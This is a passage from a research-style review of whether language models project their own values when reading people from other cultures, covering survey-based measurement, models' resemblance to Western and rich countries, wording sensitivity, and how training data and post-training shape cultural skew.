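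The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimates for an option were when the model had supposedly chosen it.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Stanford students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
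| Average | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The students' gap of 8.9 for the space programme comes from the original study. Choi and colleagues give 17.2 for that story, but that is the students' average across all four stories. With the correct figure, three of the four models have a gap at least as large as the students' on the space programme, although all four have a smaller average gap. The models' gaps also vary much more from story to story than the students' do. Mixtral's is more than twice the students' for the supermarket story and almost zero for the term paper.

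This experiment is better evidence of anchoring than of projection. Anchoring is when an estimate moves toward something that has just come up, such as a number or an answer. Here neither the student nor the choice came from the model. The supermarket story gives another reason to suspect anchoring, because when the researchers added an argument against the assigned choice, the gap reversed in all four models and the estimates followed the argument instead. In the space programme story, the gap reversed only for Llama 2, though it disappeared for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

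Choi and colleagues also checked what happened when the models chose freely. Only four combinations of model and story produced choices on both sides. The effect was clear for GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the space programme, at about 20 points each, and negligible in the other two combinations. This comes closer to projection, but the model was still playing a student, and its choice was still in the conversation when it gave its estimate. By Dawes's argument, a student who has just made a choice can also reasonably think it somewhat more common. Choices such as whether to contest a speeding fine are also weak evidence about moral values.

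The size of the gap alone can't show whether one group projects more than another. In a 2019 study that Choi and colleagues cite, the gap in the supermarket story was 39 points for Korean students and 9 for Americans. This could mean that Koreans project more. But if opinions vary less among Korean students, their own answers are better evidence about their peers, and a larger gap is reasonable.

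Some more recent work shows errors that are easy to confuse with projection. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred people's personality traits from their stated preferences. It identified every high score correctly but at most 40% of the low ones. A low score for openness may only mean that someone likes routine, but it can sound like a criticism. The researchers attribute the error to post-training that rewards socially approved answers. On this explanation, the model reads people as more admirable than they are, whether or not it would describe itself that way. To distinguish this from projection, researchers would need questions on which the model's own answer differs from the socially approved one, since the two are usually the same.

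*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups reached identical answers more often than the people whose discussions they replayed. On a subjective task, the simulated groups agreed less than people did. The excess agreement on the reasoning task was between simulated people, who did not necessarily agree with the model's own position. The paper also cites Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), whose result is closer to projection. They found that models playing assigned characters drifted toward the models' own built-in positions.

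### Surveys as the standard of truth

Measuring projection with the formula requires a value for T, which researchers usually take from a survey. If people's answers don't reflect what they value, ignorance can look like projection. For instance, people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they believe (acquiescence). Suppose this raises every national average by 0.7. The survey records 4.2, 3.6 and 2.4 for countries A, B and C, but the true figures are 3.5, 2.9 and 1.7, and the true world average is 2.7. An interpreter who is merely ignorant, and moves each country halfway to 2.7, will produce readings of 3.1, 2.8 and 2.2. These match the projection column of the first table exactly, although the interpreter's own view had no effect on them.

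Models also have response biases. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Braun used yes/no questions, so the bias may not appear on a five-point scale. If it does, a model's readings could fall below the survey figures even when the model has accurate information about the respondents.

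Researchers can check for acquiescence and projection by asking about both a statement and its reverse, such as "Adult children have a duty to care for their parents" and "Adult children have no duty to care for their parents." Acquiescence raises agreement with both statements. An interpreter who rejects the duty and projects that view onto others will instead underestimate agreement with the first statement and overestimate agreement with the second.

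Answering habits that differ between countries are harder to correct. If people in one country avoid the ends of the scale, the survey will make their views look more moderate than they are, and an interpreter who reads them correctly will seem to be relying on a stereotype. Before comparing national averages, researchers need some assurance of what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that people who care equally about something will give about the same score wherever they live. A questionnaire can rank people correctly within each country and still lack it, for example if everyone in one country scores slightly higher than people elsewhere who care just as much.

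The first version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire gave fairness a single score, so people in one country who cared mainly about equal shares could receive the same score as people in another who cared mainly about rewarding contributions. A model that correctly described this difference would then seem to be inventing it. The MFQ-2 scores the two concerns separately, which makes it a better standard for judging models, though researchers still have to check its items in any country they add.

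Even a well-designed survey item can mean different things to different people. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports that the false consensus effect is larger for questions that people can interpret in different ways. In one experiment, a general version of a question produced a larger effect than a specific version. In another, people who interpreted the options the same way tended to make the same choice. The survey statement about "long-term care" for parents is also open to interpretation, since one respondent may picture sharing a home and another paying for a nursing home. Such differences could explain some of the gap between Chinese and German answers, but the gap is so wide that it probably reflects more than that.

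The survey's translators also had to interpret people. Suppose a translator used the community's word *talu* for "right", but it actually means "respectful". Respondents may then agree that refusing a job abroad is *talu* without thinking that it is right. The survey will record a moral conviction they don't hold, and a model that interprets them correctly will appear wrong. Comparing a model with a survey therefore means comparing two interpretations, although the survey's has the advantage of coming from many people's own answers.

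Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training the model further to change its own answer. If that answer moves from 2.0 to 4.0 and each reading then rises by 1.0, the weight on the model's own answer is 0.5. A fixed fault in the survey doesn't affect this estimate. The training could also teach the model new facts or a new habit of agreeing with statements, so the researchers would need to check its readings on unrelated questions. Without a trustworthy value for T, they could show that the model's own view influences its readings, but not whether that influence makes the readings less accurate.

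## Which populations language models' own answers resemble

The formula for projection also requires O, the interpreter's own answer. A person can state theirs, but a language model may answer the same question differently in different conversations. People within a country also give different answers. Researchers therefore usually compare how often the model gives each answer with the percentage of people in a country who give it.

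### Giving a survey to a model

To get a model's own answer to a survey question, the researcher writes a prompt containing only the question and the possible answers. For the question about caring for parents, the prompt would contain the survey's statement and its five options. The researcher can then ask the question many times and count the answers. With some models, the researcher can instead look up the probability that the model gives to each option's number or letter and scale these probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

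These percentages mean different things for a model and a country. The 10.5% of German respondents who strongly agreed with the statement are particular people, whose other opinions are related to that one. If a model strongly agrees 10.5% of the time, the figure only measures how often one system gives that answer.

Researchers then measure how far the model's answers are from each country's. *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of shifting along the scale that would turn one set of answers into the other. For a question with k options,

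distance = (|M₁ − C₁| + |M₂ − C₂| + … + |Mₖ₋₁ − Cₖ₋₁|) / (k − 1)

Here M₁ is the share of the model's answers at the first option, M₂ is the share at the first or second, and so on. C₁, C₂ and so on are the same shares for the country. If a model always answers "agree" on the five-point scale, its distance is 0.25 from a country where everyone strongly agrees and 0.75 from one where everyone strongly disagrees.

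Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. It gives both of these imaginary countries the maximum distance of 1, because neither shares any answers with the model. Two studies can therefore rank countries differently even if their models answer identically. Both measures are also relative, so the nearest country may still answer very differently from the model.

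### GPT and the World Values Survey

In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations, using World Values Survey data from 2017 to 2022. They sampled 1,000 answers from GPT for each question, roughly as many as a national survey would collect. Across the 262 variables left after data cleaning, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group was Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

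The main test correlated GPT's answers with each nation's average answers to give every nation a resemblance score, then compared these scores with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 nations for which that measure was available, the correlation was −0.70, so GPT's answers tended to resemble a nation's less the more its culture differed from America's.

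A country's resemblance to GPT's answers was even more closely related to its development. Resemblance correlated at 0.85 with both average income and the United Nations' Human Development Index, and at 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. GPT's answers may therefore have resembled those of rich countries rather than Western ones.

Qi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the five parts of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, 47 World Values Survey questions and scored 64 countries and territories on each part. National income best predicted how closely the model's answers resembled a country's, and being Western also made a difference. Education, industry and democracy had no clear effect once the analysis accounted for the other factors. The result is only suggestive about the model's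 own answers, because the prompts told it to answer as an average person, sometimes in a named country and sometimes in an unnamed one. The researchers chose the older model partly because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more questions and tended to put nearly all the probability on one option.

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a test of thinking style. In the triad task, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two that are most closely related. They can pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, or shampoo with hair because they are used together. WEIRD people choose by category more often than others do. In a comparison with 31 populations, GPT chose by category about as often as people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The result suggests that the resemblance extended beyond opinions, although nearly all the human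 participants took the test on a website and may not be typical of their countries.

Another task asked GPT to list ten ways "an average person" might identify themselves, starting with "I am". WEIRD people tend to answer such questions with personal traits, such as being hard-working, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. GPT mostly listed personal traits. Because the task asked about people in general rather than GPT itself, this suggests that GPT may be like the reader of American books, whose ignorance about other countries looks like projection. But the question was in English and named no country, so GPT's lists might have reasonably described an average English speaker.

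### Closest to Americans, but not typical of them

Atari and colleagues also reduced the survey to its main dimensions of variation. The first two together accounted for about a third of the differences. GPT was again near WEIRD countries on those two, but on the third and fourth it was an outlier compared with every human population.

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys, and tested one of the company's models on it. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When it was asked in Russian, its answers were still no closer to Russians' than to Americans'.

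On some survey questions, the model's answers resemble one side of an American disagreement more than they resemble American opinion as a whole. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41.2% of Americans chose it, as did 48.7% of people in Turkey and 83.1% in Russia, so the model was closest to the Americans but still about 40 points away. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, while about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose that answer.

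A model that projected its own answers onto other people would misjudge many Americans too. For example, it would underestimate how many of them put the economy first and how many disapprove of sex outside marriage.

### Newer models and European opinion

Later studies mostly agree with the early ones. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) describes resemblance to the United States or other Western countries as a recurring finding, including when researchers ask in other languages. It also cites an exception. Masoud and colleagues used a questionnaire based on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, and found that GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

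Being better at a language doesn't reliably bring a model's answers closer to local opinion. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared answers from three families of models with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better as they got better at a language, but models from OpenAI and the research institute AI2 showed no consistent pattern.

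The most detailed recent evidence comes from Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times in English and took the most common answer. They then compared it with the answers of 50,116 people interviewed in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The score for one person and one question is

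1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / number of options

The models matched people in Scandinavia and central Europe best, and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries worst. The gap between Sweden, the best match, and Bulgaria, the worst, was 0.09, which is about half a point on a five-point question or one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Giving every country the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics hardly changed the differences, so Sweden didn't come first merely because it has more of the kinds of people the models match well.

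Scores also varied within countries, with richer, better educated and less religious people tending to score higher. Protestants scored about 0.05 above Muslims, who had the lowest average of any social group in the study. The pattern was similar across models from American, European and Chinese companies.

A model's average score is harder to interpret than these differences, as the table shows for five of the ten models.

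| Model | Questions with the same answer all 20 times | Refusals | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.9% | 8.5% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.9% | 20.8% | 0.75 |
| Mistral Large | 66.0% | 0.8% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.8% | 4.6% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.1% | 1.2% | 0.61 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest scores of the ten models, but Wightman and colleagues note that both also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which protects against very low scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that answers 5 can't score below 0.55 with anyone, whereas a model that answers 0 scores only 0.09 with a person who answers 10. A high average may therefore reflect cautious answers more than shared values. The researchers found that some groups' habit of giving more extreme answers mostly didn't explain the differences between groups and countries.

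The study can't show whether these models are closer to Bulgarians than to Moroccans or Chinese people, because the survey didn't cover Morocco or China. The study also used only one wording of each question.

### Answers that change with the wording

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how much wording affects language models' answers. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Respondents must agree or disagree with each of its 62 statements about politics, religion, sex and society, with no neutral option.

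When the prompt listed the options but didn't insist on a choice, all ten models often failed to choose. A small Mistral model chose most often, about three quarters of the time, and two versions of GPT-4 never did. Of the 100 non-answers the researchers examined, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion. Most earlier studies using the test had forced models to choose. If a model normally sets out both sides of a question, its forced choice may not influence how it interprets other people.

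Röttger and colleagues then forced two of the models to choose an answer, wording the request in ten slightly different ways. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Changes in wording reversed its answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and the small Mistral model's on 14. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the same test.

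The answers changed again when the models gave their opinions in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. This suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement, or that free writing encouraged disagreement, more than it suggests a change in values.

Larger models have similar problems. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical difference between countries on the same questions. A researcher who asks a model about family duty only once could therefore mistake the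 effect of option order for a cultural leaning.

A model's answers also depend on the options it is given. Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries but added a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. When they removed that option, it again favoured some countries over others.

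A model can appear to resemble a population even when its answers have no content. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* reports a test of 43 models on a questionnaire from the US Census Bureau. The models favoured certain positions and labels, such as the letter "A", and once the researchers shuffled the options, the answers were close to random. A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. But the questionnaire covers matters such as housing and income, which a language model doesn't have, so random answers are unsurprising and are weaker evidence about how models answer questions of value.

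### Whether there is a lean at all

A model's answers to individual questions can be unstable even if its overall lean is stable. If wording pushes answers in different directions on different questions, much of the effect will cancel out over a survey with hundreds of questions. GPT could contradict itself about many things and still be closer overall to Canadians than to Pakistanis. Röttger and colleagues found something similar when they reworded the test for two models. Both stayed in the test's libertarian left quarter under all ten wordings, though they moved around within it.

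A constant habit, such as favouring the first option, is more of a problem because it doesn't cancel out. It could make several models falsely appear close to the same countries. This could have affected the European study, which always listed the options in the survey's own order, but some of its questions provide a check. One asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and another whether the respondent would be ashamed of a gay relative. The supportive answer is at the start of the scale for the first question and at the end for the second. Wightman and colleagues say that most models either refused questions about gay rights and gender equality or answered in favour of equal rights, a pattern that a preference for one end of the scale can't explain.

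In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), Boelaert and colleagues argue instead that models' answers aren't consistently biased toward any social group. On each topic a model's answers are strongly biased and vary little, but the direction of the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. Its answers might resemble Swedes' on one question, Egyptians' on another and nobody's on a third. The researchers call this pattern "machine bias" and conclude that models can't replace people in opinion research.

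This fits the near-certain answers that Durmus and colleagues found, and the dimensions on which GPT resembled no human population. But purely random bias seems unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.70 with cultural distance, or similar patterns across Europe in models from four companies. Most plausibly, both accounts are partly right. Models' own answers lean toward those of rich Western countries on average, but on a particular question they may be far from those countries' answers too. A model's answer to the question at hand is therefore more useful for testing projection than knowing which country the model most resembles.

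### Topics with a steady own answer

A small error in O can greatly change the estimated weight of projection. In the earlier example with three countries, an own answer of 2.0 gave a weight of 0.5. If the interpreter is a model and a slightly different prompt changes its own answer to 2.7, the same readings imply a weight of 1, which would mean that the model attributes its own view to everyone.

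Models' answers are most likely to be consistent on gay rights and gender equality. The European study covers current models from several companies, and most of them gave supportive answers if they answered at all, while people in the surveyed countries disagree about these questions. Models' broad political leanings also seem fairly consistent. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by David Rozado that these leanings point in the same direction on different questionnaires. Models may also consistently show equal concern for people of different nationalities, but the evidence comes from GPT-4o alone and depends on offering a neutral option.

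Religion and tradition are less promising places to find a steady lean. Khan and colleagues cite two studies of OpenAI's models. Tao and colleagues placed the models on a map of cultural values and found that they leaned consistently toward self-expression but varied much more between traditional and secular values. Santurkar and colleagues found that models with generally liberal opinions gave conservative answers about religion. Sex outside marriage also looks unpromising, because GPT-3.5 changed its answer so easily. The Anthropic model's strong preference for democracy over the economy might be steady, but one wording of the question isn't enough to show it.

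None of these studies reports that a model has a consistent answer of its own on whether adult children must care for their parents. A model's general resemblance to Americans is not a good reason to assume its answer would be individualist. Khan and colleagues found that even for human populations, one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions were a poor predictor of how countries would group on all six. A model's support for gay rights may be just as poor a predictor of its answer on family duty.

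Researchers could find out by asking the model about that duty in several wordings, with the options in both orders, with and without a neutral answer, and in free text. They could also include the reversed statement, that adult children have no such duty. If the model's answers are roughly consistent, researchers can use them as O. If the model sets out both sides whenever it can, or changes its answer with the wording, it has no clear view of its own that researchers could look for in its readings of the woman who stayed with her parents.

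## How training gives a model its cultural skew

Models' lean toward rich Western countries could come from the text they learned to predict or from post-training, and the source matters for the charge of projection. If it comes from the text, a model may be like the reader of American books, who misjudges people without projecting. If it comes from post-training, researchers can compare a model before and after that training to see whether its readings of other people change along with its own answers.

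### The text

English makes up 44.8% of a late-2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public copy of the web, according to *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026). Of the 24 languages the paper lists, Russian is second with 6.1%, while Arabic has 0.65% and Hindi 0.19%. English has about 90 times as much text per speaker as Hindi. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) found that developers of models with downloadable weights train them on text with an even larger share of English than Common Crawl has.

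These shares are only a rough guide to whose values the text contains, because Indians and Nigerians also write in English. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) compared countries that share a language by asking 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, without naming a country. In English, the models favoured American answers over South African, Australian and New Zealand ones, and in French they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Countries with more speakers did better, but not in proportion. A tenfold larger population raised a country's score by only 0.19, where a score of 1 means the country is neither over- nor under-represented. The models' answers may reflect how much text there is about each country, but the study measured population, not text.

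The evidence so far concerns facts, but Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied moral concepts in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. A model turns each passage it reads into long lists of numbers, and the researchers tested whether these numbers separate passages about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity from passages about social conventions. In all seven models that had learned only to predict text, the numbers did so for all five concerns, though sometimes weakly. Models therefore seem to pick up moral concepts before post-training. But a model can recognise a concern with purity without sharing it, so this doesn't show that the training text makes a model's own answers WEIRD.

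Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked for the sources of OLMo 2's moral reasoning by searching its public training data for documents that matched phrases in its answers word for word. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from the first stage of training and 2.8% from post-training. The first stage uses far more text, so it would probably supply most of the matches even if it weren't the main cause of the reasoning. The matches covered only about 3% of the words in the answers, and Farid and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgement.

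### Examples and ratings

The evidence about post-training is more direct, because researchers can give a model the same questions before and after it. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was an early study of this kind, using 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered. Before post-training, Meta's Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. Afterwards it was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The model was already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and post-training widened the gap from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The gaps for Germany and Australia barely changed. The shifts are small, but other models moved the same way.

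These results don't prove that post-training created the lean. Models that have only learned to predict text are often poor at multiple-choice questions, and near-random answers can hide a lean. Perhaps Llama 2 had already picked up a lean toward American opinion from its training text, and post-training only made its answers coherent enough to show it.

Post-training usually begins with examples of good answers. Ryan and colleagues tested several chat models, including Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, and Tülu, whose examples were 13.1% non-English. The non-English examples helped Tülu answer questions in several other languages, but the opinions it expressed still moved toward America's.

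The next stage of training uses ratings of the model's answers. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict these ratings, then train the chat model to score well with it. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model behind a chat model called Starling with questions such as which country has the best flag. On average, it rated the United States above 99.4% of other countries, and its ranking correlated at 0.93 with how favourably Americans had rated a list of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling didn't adopt this ranking. Its own closely resembled that of the model it started from, perhaps because questions about countries rarely came up at this stage. A skew in the ratings may therefore have little effect on topics that post-training doesn't cover.

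### Japan and the United States

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues studied which countries models default to when a question about culture names none. They wrote 1,320 such questions and translated them, for a total of 31,680 questions in 24 languages. In one, the model has to choose a place and describe the values that shape family life there. A second model then identified the countries in each answer.

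All eight models compared across languages mostly chose countries where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, with a tie for Google's Gemini. When the questions were in English, the models still named Japan more often than the United States, 2,893 times to 2,028, even though the United States counts as a home country for English.

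To find out when this pattern appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave the English questions to OLMo models from several stages of training. The table shows how often each version named the two countries. Evenness ranges from 0 (every mention is of the same country) to 1 (the model names all its countries equally often).

| Model | Stage | Japan | United States | Questions without a usable answer | Evenness |
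|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Text only | 64 | 97 | 109 | 0.84 |
| | After examples | 130 | 520 | 252 | 0.63 |
| | Final | 163 | 566 | 53 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Text only | 61 | 216 | 155 | 0.77 |
| | After examples | 361 | 390 | 33 | 0.65 |
| | Final | 221 | 368 | 44 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Text only | 35 | 186 | 608 | 0.74 |
| | After examples | 395 | 212 | 85 | 0.66 |
| | Final | 478 | 171 | 41 | 0.64 |
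| OLMo 3 7B Think | Text only | 35 | 186 | 608 | 0.74 |
| | After examples | 453 | 213 | 88 | 0.66 |
| | Final | 386 | 289 | 200 | 0.68 |

Some early versions left many more questions unanswered, so the raw counts exaggerate the change, but it is still large among answered questions. Combined mentions of Japan and the United States rose from between 13 and 31 per 100 answers to between 46 and 60, and most of the rise came with the examples. Mentions of both countries didn't always rise. In OLMo 3 7B, mentions of the United States fell from about 26 per 100 answers to 13, while mentions of Japan rose from 5 to 37.

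Results were similar for eight other pairs of models. Post-training increased mentions of Japan in all eight, but mentions of the United States in only four. The researchers had to prompt the early versions differently, with worked examples to imitate. When they gave finished OLMo models the same prompt, the models still favoured Japan and the United States, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the result.

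A model that often uses Japan as an example doesn't necessarily have Japanese values. The people or models that write examples for post-training may choose Japan when they need an example of a distinctive culture. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), models rated 150 everyday situations with no society named. Out of 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest to their ratings, depending on the model. So their ratings were fairly close to American norms, whichever country they might use as an example.

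Mor-Lan and colleagues found another pattern that can look like a cultural lean. In languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, though it was correct for the countries concerned only 26% of the time. Post-training increased this excess in every model family they compared. This seems to be mainly because post-training teaches models to list several possible answers, and one of the extra answers is often American. Asked in Korean for the international phone code, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Models whose lists grew more also showed a larger increase in American bias, with a correlation of 0.95. Using the United States as a default comparison is different from preferring American values.

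### Written principles

Some developers also use written principles in post-training. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using a constitution it published in January 2026. Such a document could easily carry a skew. A principle about respecting people's right to run their own lives might lead a model to treat the career as what the woman really wanted and her parents as an obstacle. Another principle might teach the model to set out both sides of a moral question, which would weaken its own answer or just hide it. To measure such effects, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their principles, and none of these studies does that.

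### Asking in Hindi or Arabic

The language of a question affects at least the cultural setting of a model's answer, whether or not it also brings in the values of that language's speakers. When Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked questions in Hindi or Arabic, about 70% of answers named a country where that language is official. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, gave five models 20 requests for advice in six languages, with no cultural clues in the requests. After the replies were translated into English, another model could usually still identify the culture each one drew on. A woman who asks in Hindi whether to take a job abroad may therefore get advice that assumes she has an Indian family, even if she doesn't.

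The moral judgements themselves follow local opinion much less well. Farid and colleagues gave 13 models dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had already judged. The table shows how well the models matched the majority in each language, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language | Match with native speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
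| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation can't explain the gap, since people judged the dilemmas in their own languages. But the models may just be worse at Hindi. Their reasoning was shorter in Hindi, and a model that understands a dilemma poorly will disagree with people whatever its values are.

Farid and colleagues also examined the best-performing model's reasons. It relied mainly on consequences in five of the languages and on duty in Hindi. The researchers say the emphasis on duty broadly fits earlier work on South Asia. But the models agreed least with native speakers in Hindi, so a model can cite duty more often without reaching the conclusions that Hindi speakers reach. The MFQ-2 scores of the people who had judged the dilemmas also did not help predict the models' choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

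A model might judge a story differently in Chinese because of how it reads the story or because of how it reasons about it. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two by giving models English and Chinese stories and telling them to reason in one language or the other. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese. Across the nine models that could do all four combinations, changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the story's language shifted them by 3.5.

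The instruction was to think as a native Chinese speaker, so the models' role-playing could explain some of the larger effect. People's judgements also change with language. Li and colleagues cite evidence that bilinguals often care more about consequences when they face a dilemma in a foreign language, even though their upbringing is the same whichever language they use.

The shift didn't bring models closer to Chinese opinion overall, either. On a set of Chinese dilemmas, the human verdicts went against the narrator half the time, compared with an average of 29.7% for the models' verdicts. Most models became even more lenient in Chinese. The human figure is a little uncertain because the researchers converted multiple-choice questions into stories with a yes-or-no verdict. Still, the result fits what Durmus and colleagues found when they asked an Anthropic model questions in Russian.

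### Models from China and the United States

Comparing models from different countries is the closest thing to an experiment on how the culture behind the training data affects a model. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions from established psychological scales to two versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and two of ErnieBot, from the Chinese company Baidu. Each company's models largely reflected the norms, values and ways of thinking of the culture behind their training data.

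This is good evidence that the lean toward the West isn't inevitable, but it doesn't identify the cause. The two companies may use different text, examples, raters and rules about what a chatbot may say. Comparisons can also change the builder and the language of the questions at the same time. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) first compares American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese, so a difference could come from either. It then compares each model with itself in the other language, which is a better test of language's effect.

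The influence of the builder's country and a pattern common to models from different countries can both appear in the same models. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues studied three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Post-training raised mentions of China from 32 to 310 in the smallest, from 35 to 140 in the middle one and from 67 to 192 in the largest, while it lowered them in all five of the non-Chinese models. The researchers describe post-training as making models from everywhere more alike, but it widened the difference in how often they mentioned China. Mentions of Japan rose in the Qwen models as they did in the others. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that post-training made Qwen and another Chinese model, GLM, more likely to give American facts. Wightman and colleagues also found similar patterns in Chinese and Western models.

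Shared training material could explain this common pattern. Developers in different countries train on much of the same web data and use each other's models. For three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues traced, the ratings came from OpenAI's GPT-4, not people. An American model's preferences can spread this way even to models whose developers hired no American raters.

The skew therefore doesn't simply follow the builder's country or the language of the question. Most likely, text and examples that many developers share produce a common lean, which each developer's post-training adds to or changes. How much of the common lean comes from the text is still unclear, because the answers of a model trained only to predict text don't reliably reflect what it has learned. To test for projection, comparing a Qwen model before and after post-training would be better than comparing Qwen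 with GPT, because both versions of Qwen learned about life in China and Germany from the same text.

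## How models predict the values of people in other countries

The most direct way to test a model's readings is to ask it what people in a named country value and compare its answer with a survey of those people. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) did this for 48 countries, using the six moral concerns in the MFQ-2.

The human answers came from 90,802 people, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, and the researchers weighted them to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They asked several versions of GPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate each statement from 1 to 5. Repeating every question ten times gave them 103,680 model answers. They also ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. To measure how wrong a model was about a country as a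 whole, they used the Euclidean distance:

distance = √[(R₁ − H₁)² + (R₂ − H₂)² + … + (R₆ − H₆)²]

Each R is the model's reading of one concern, and each H is the human average for it. A model that is half a point off on all six concerns has a distance of about 1.2.

The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Distances don't show direction, so the researchers also checked whether the models' estimates were too high or too low. The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about moral concerns overall, and underestimated it for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated how much people value equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernized ones, and tended to overestimate how much people in Western countries value care and authority. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral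 Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a map that shows smaller errors for Western countries, at least for GPT-4o.

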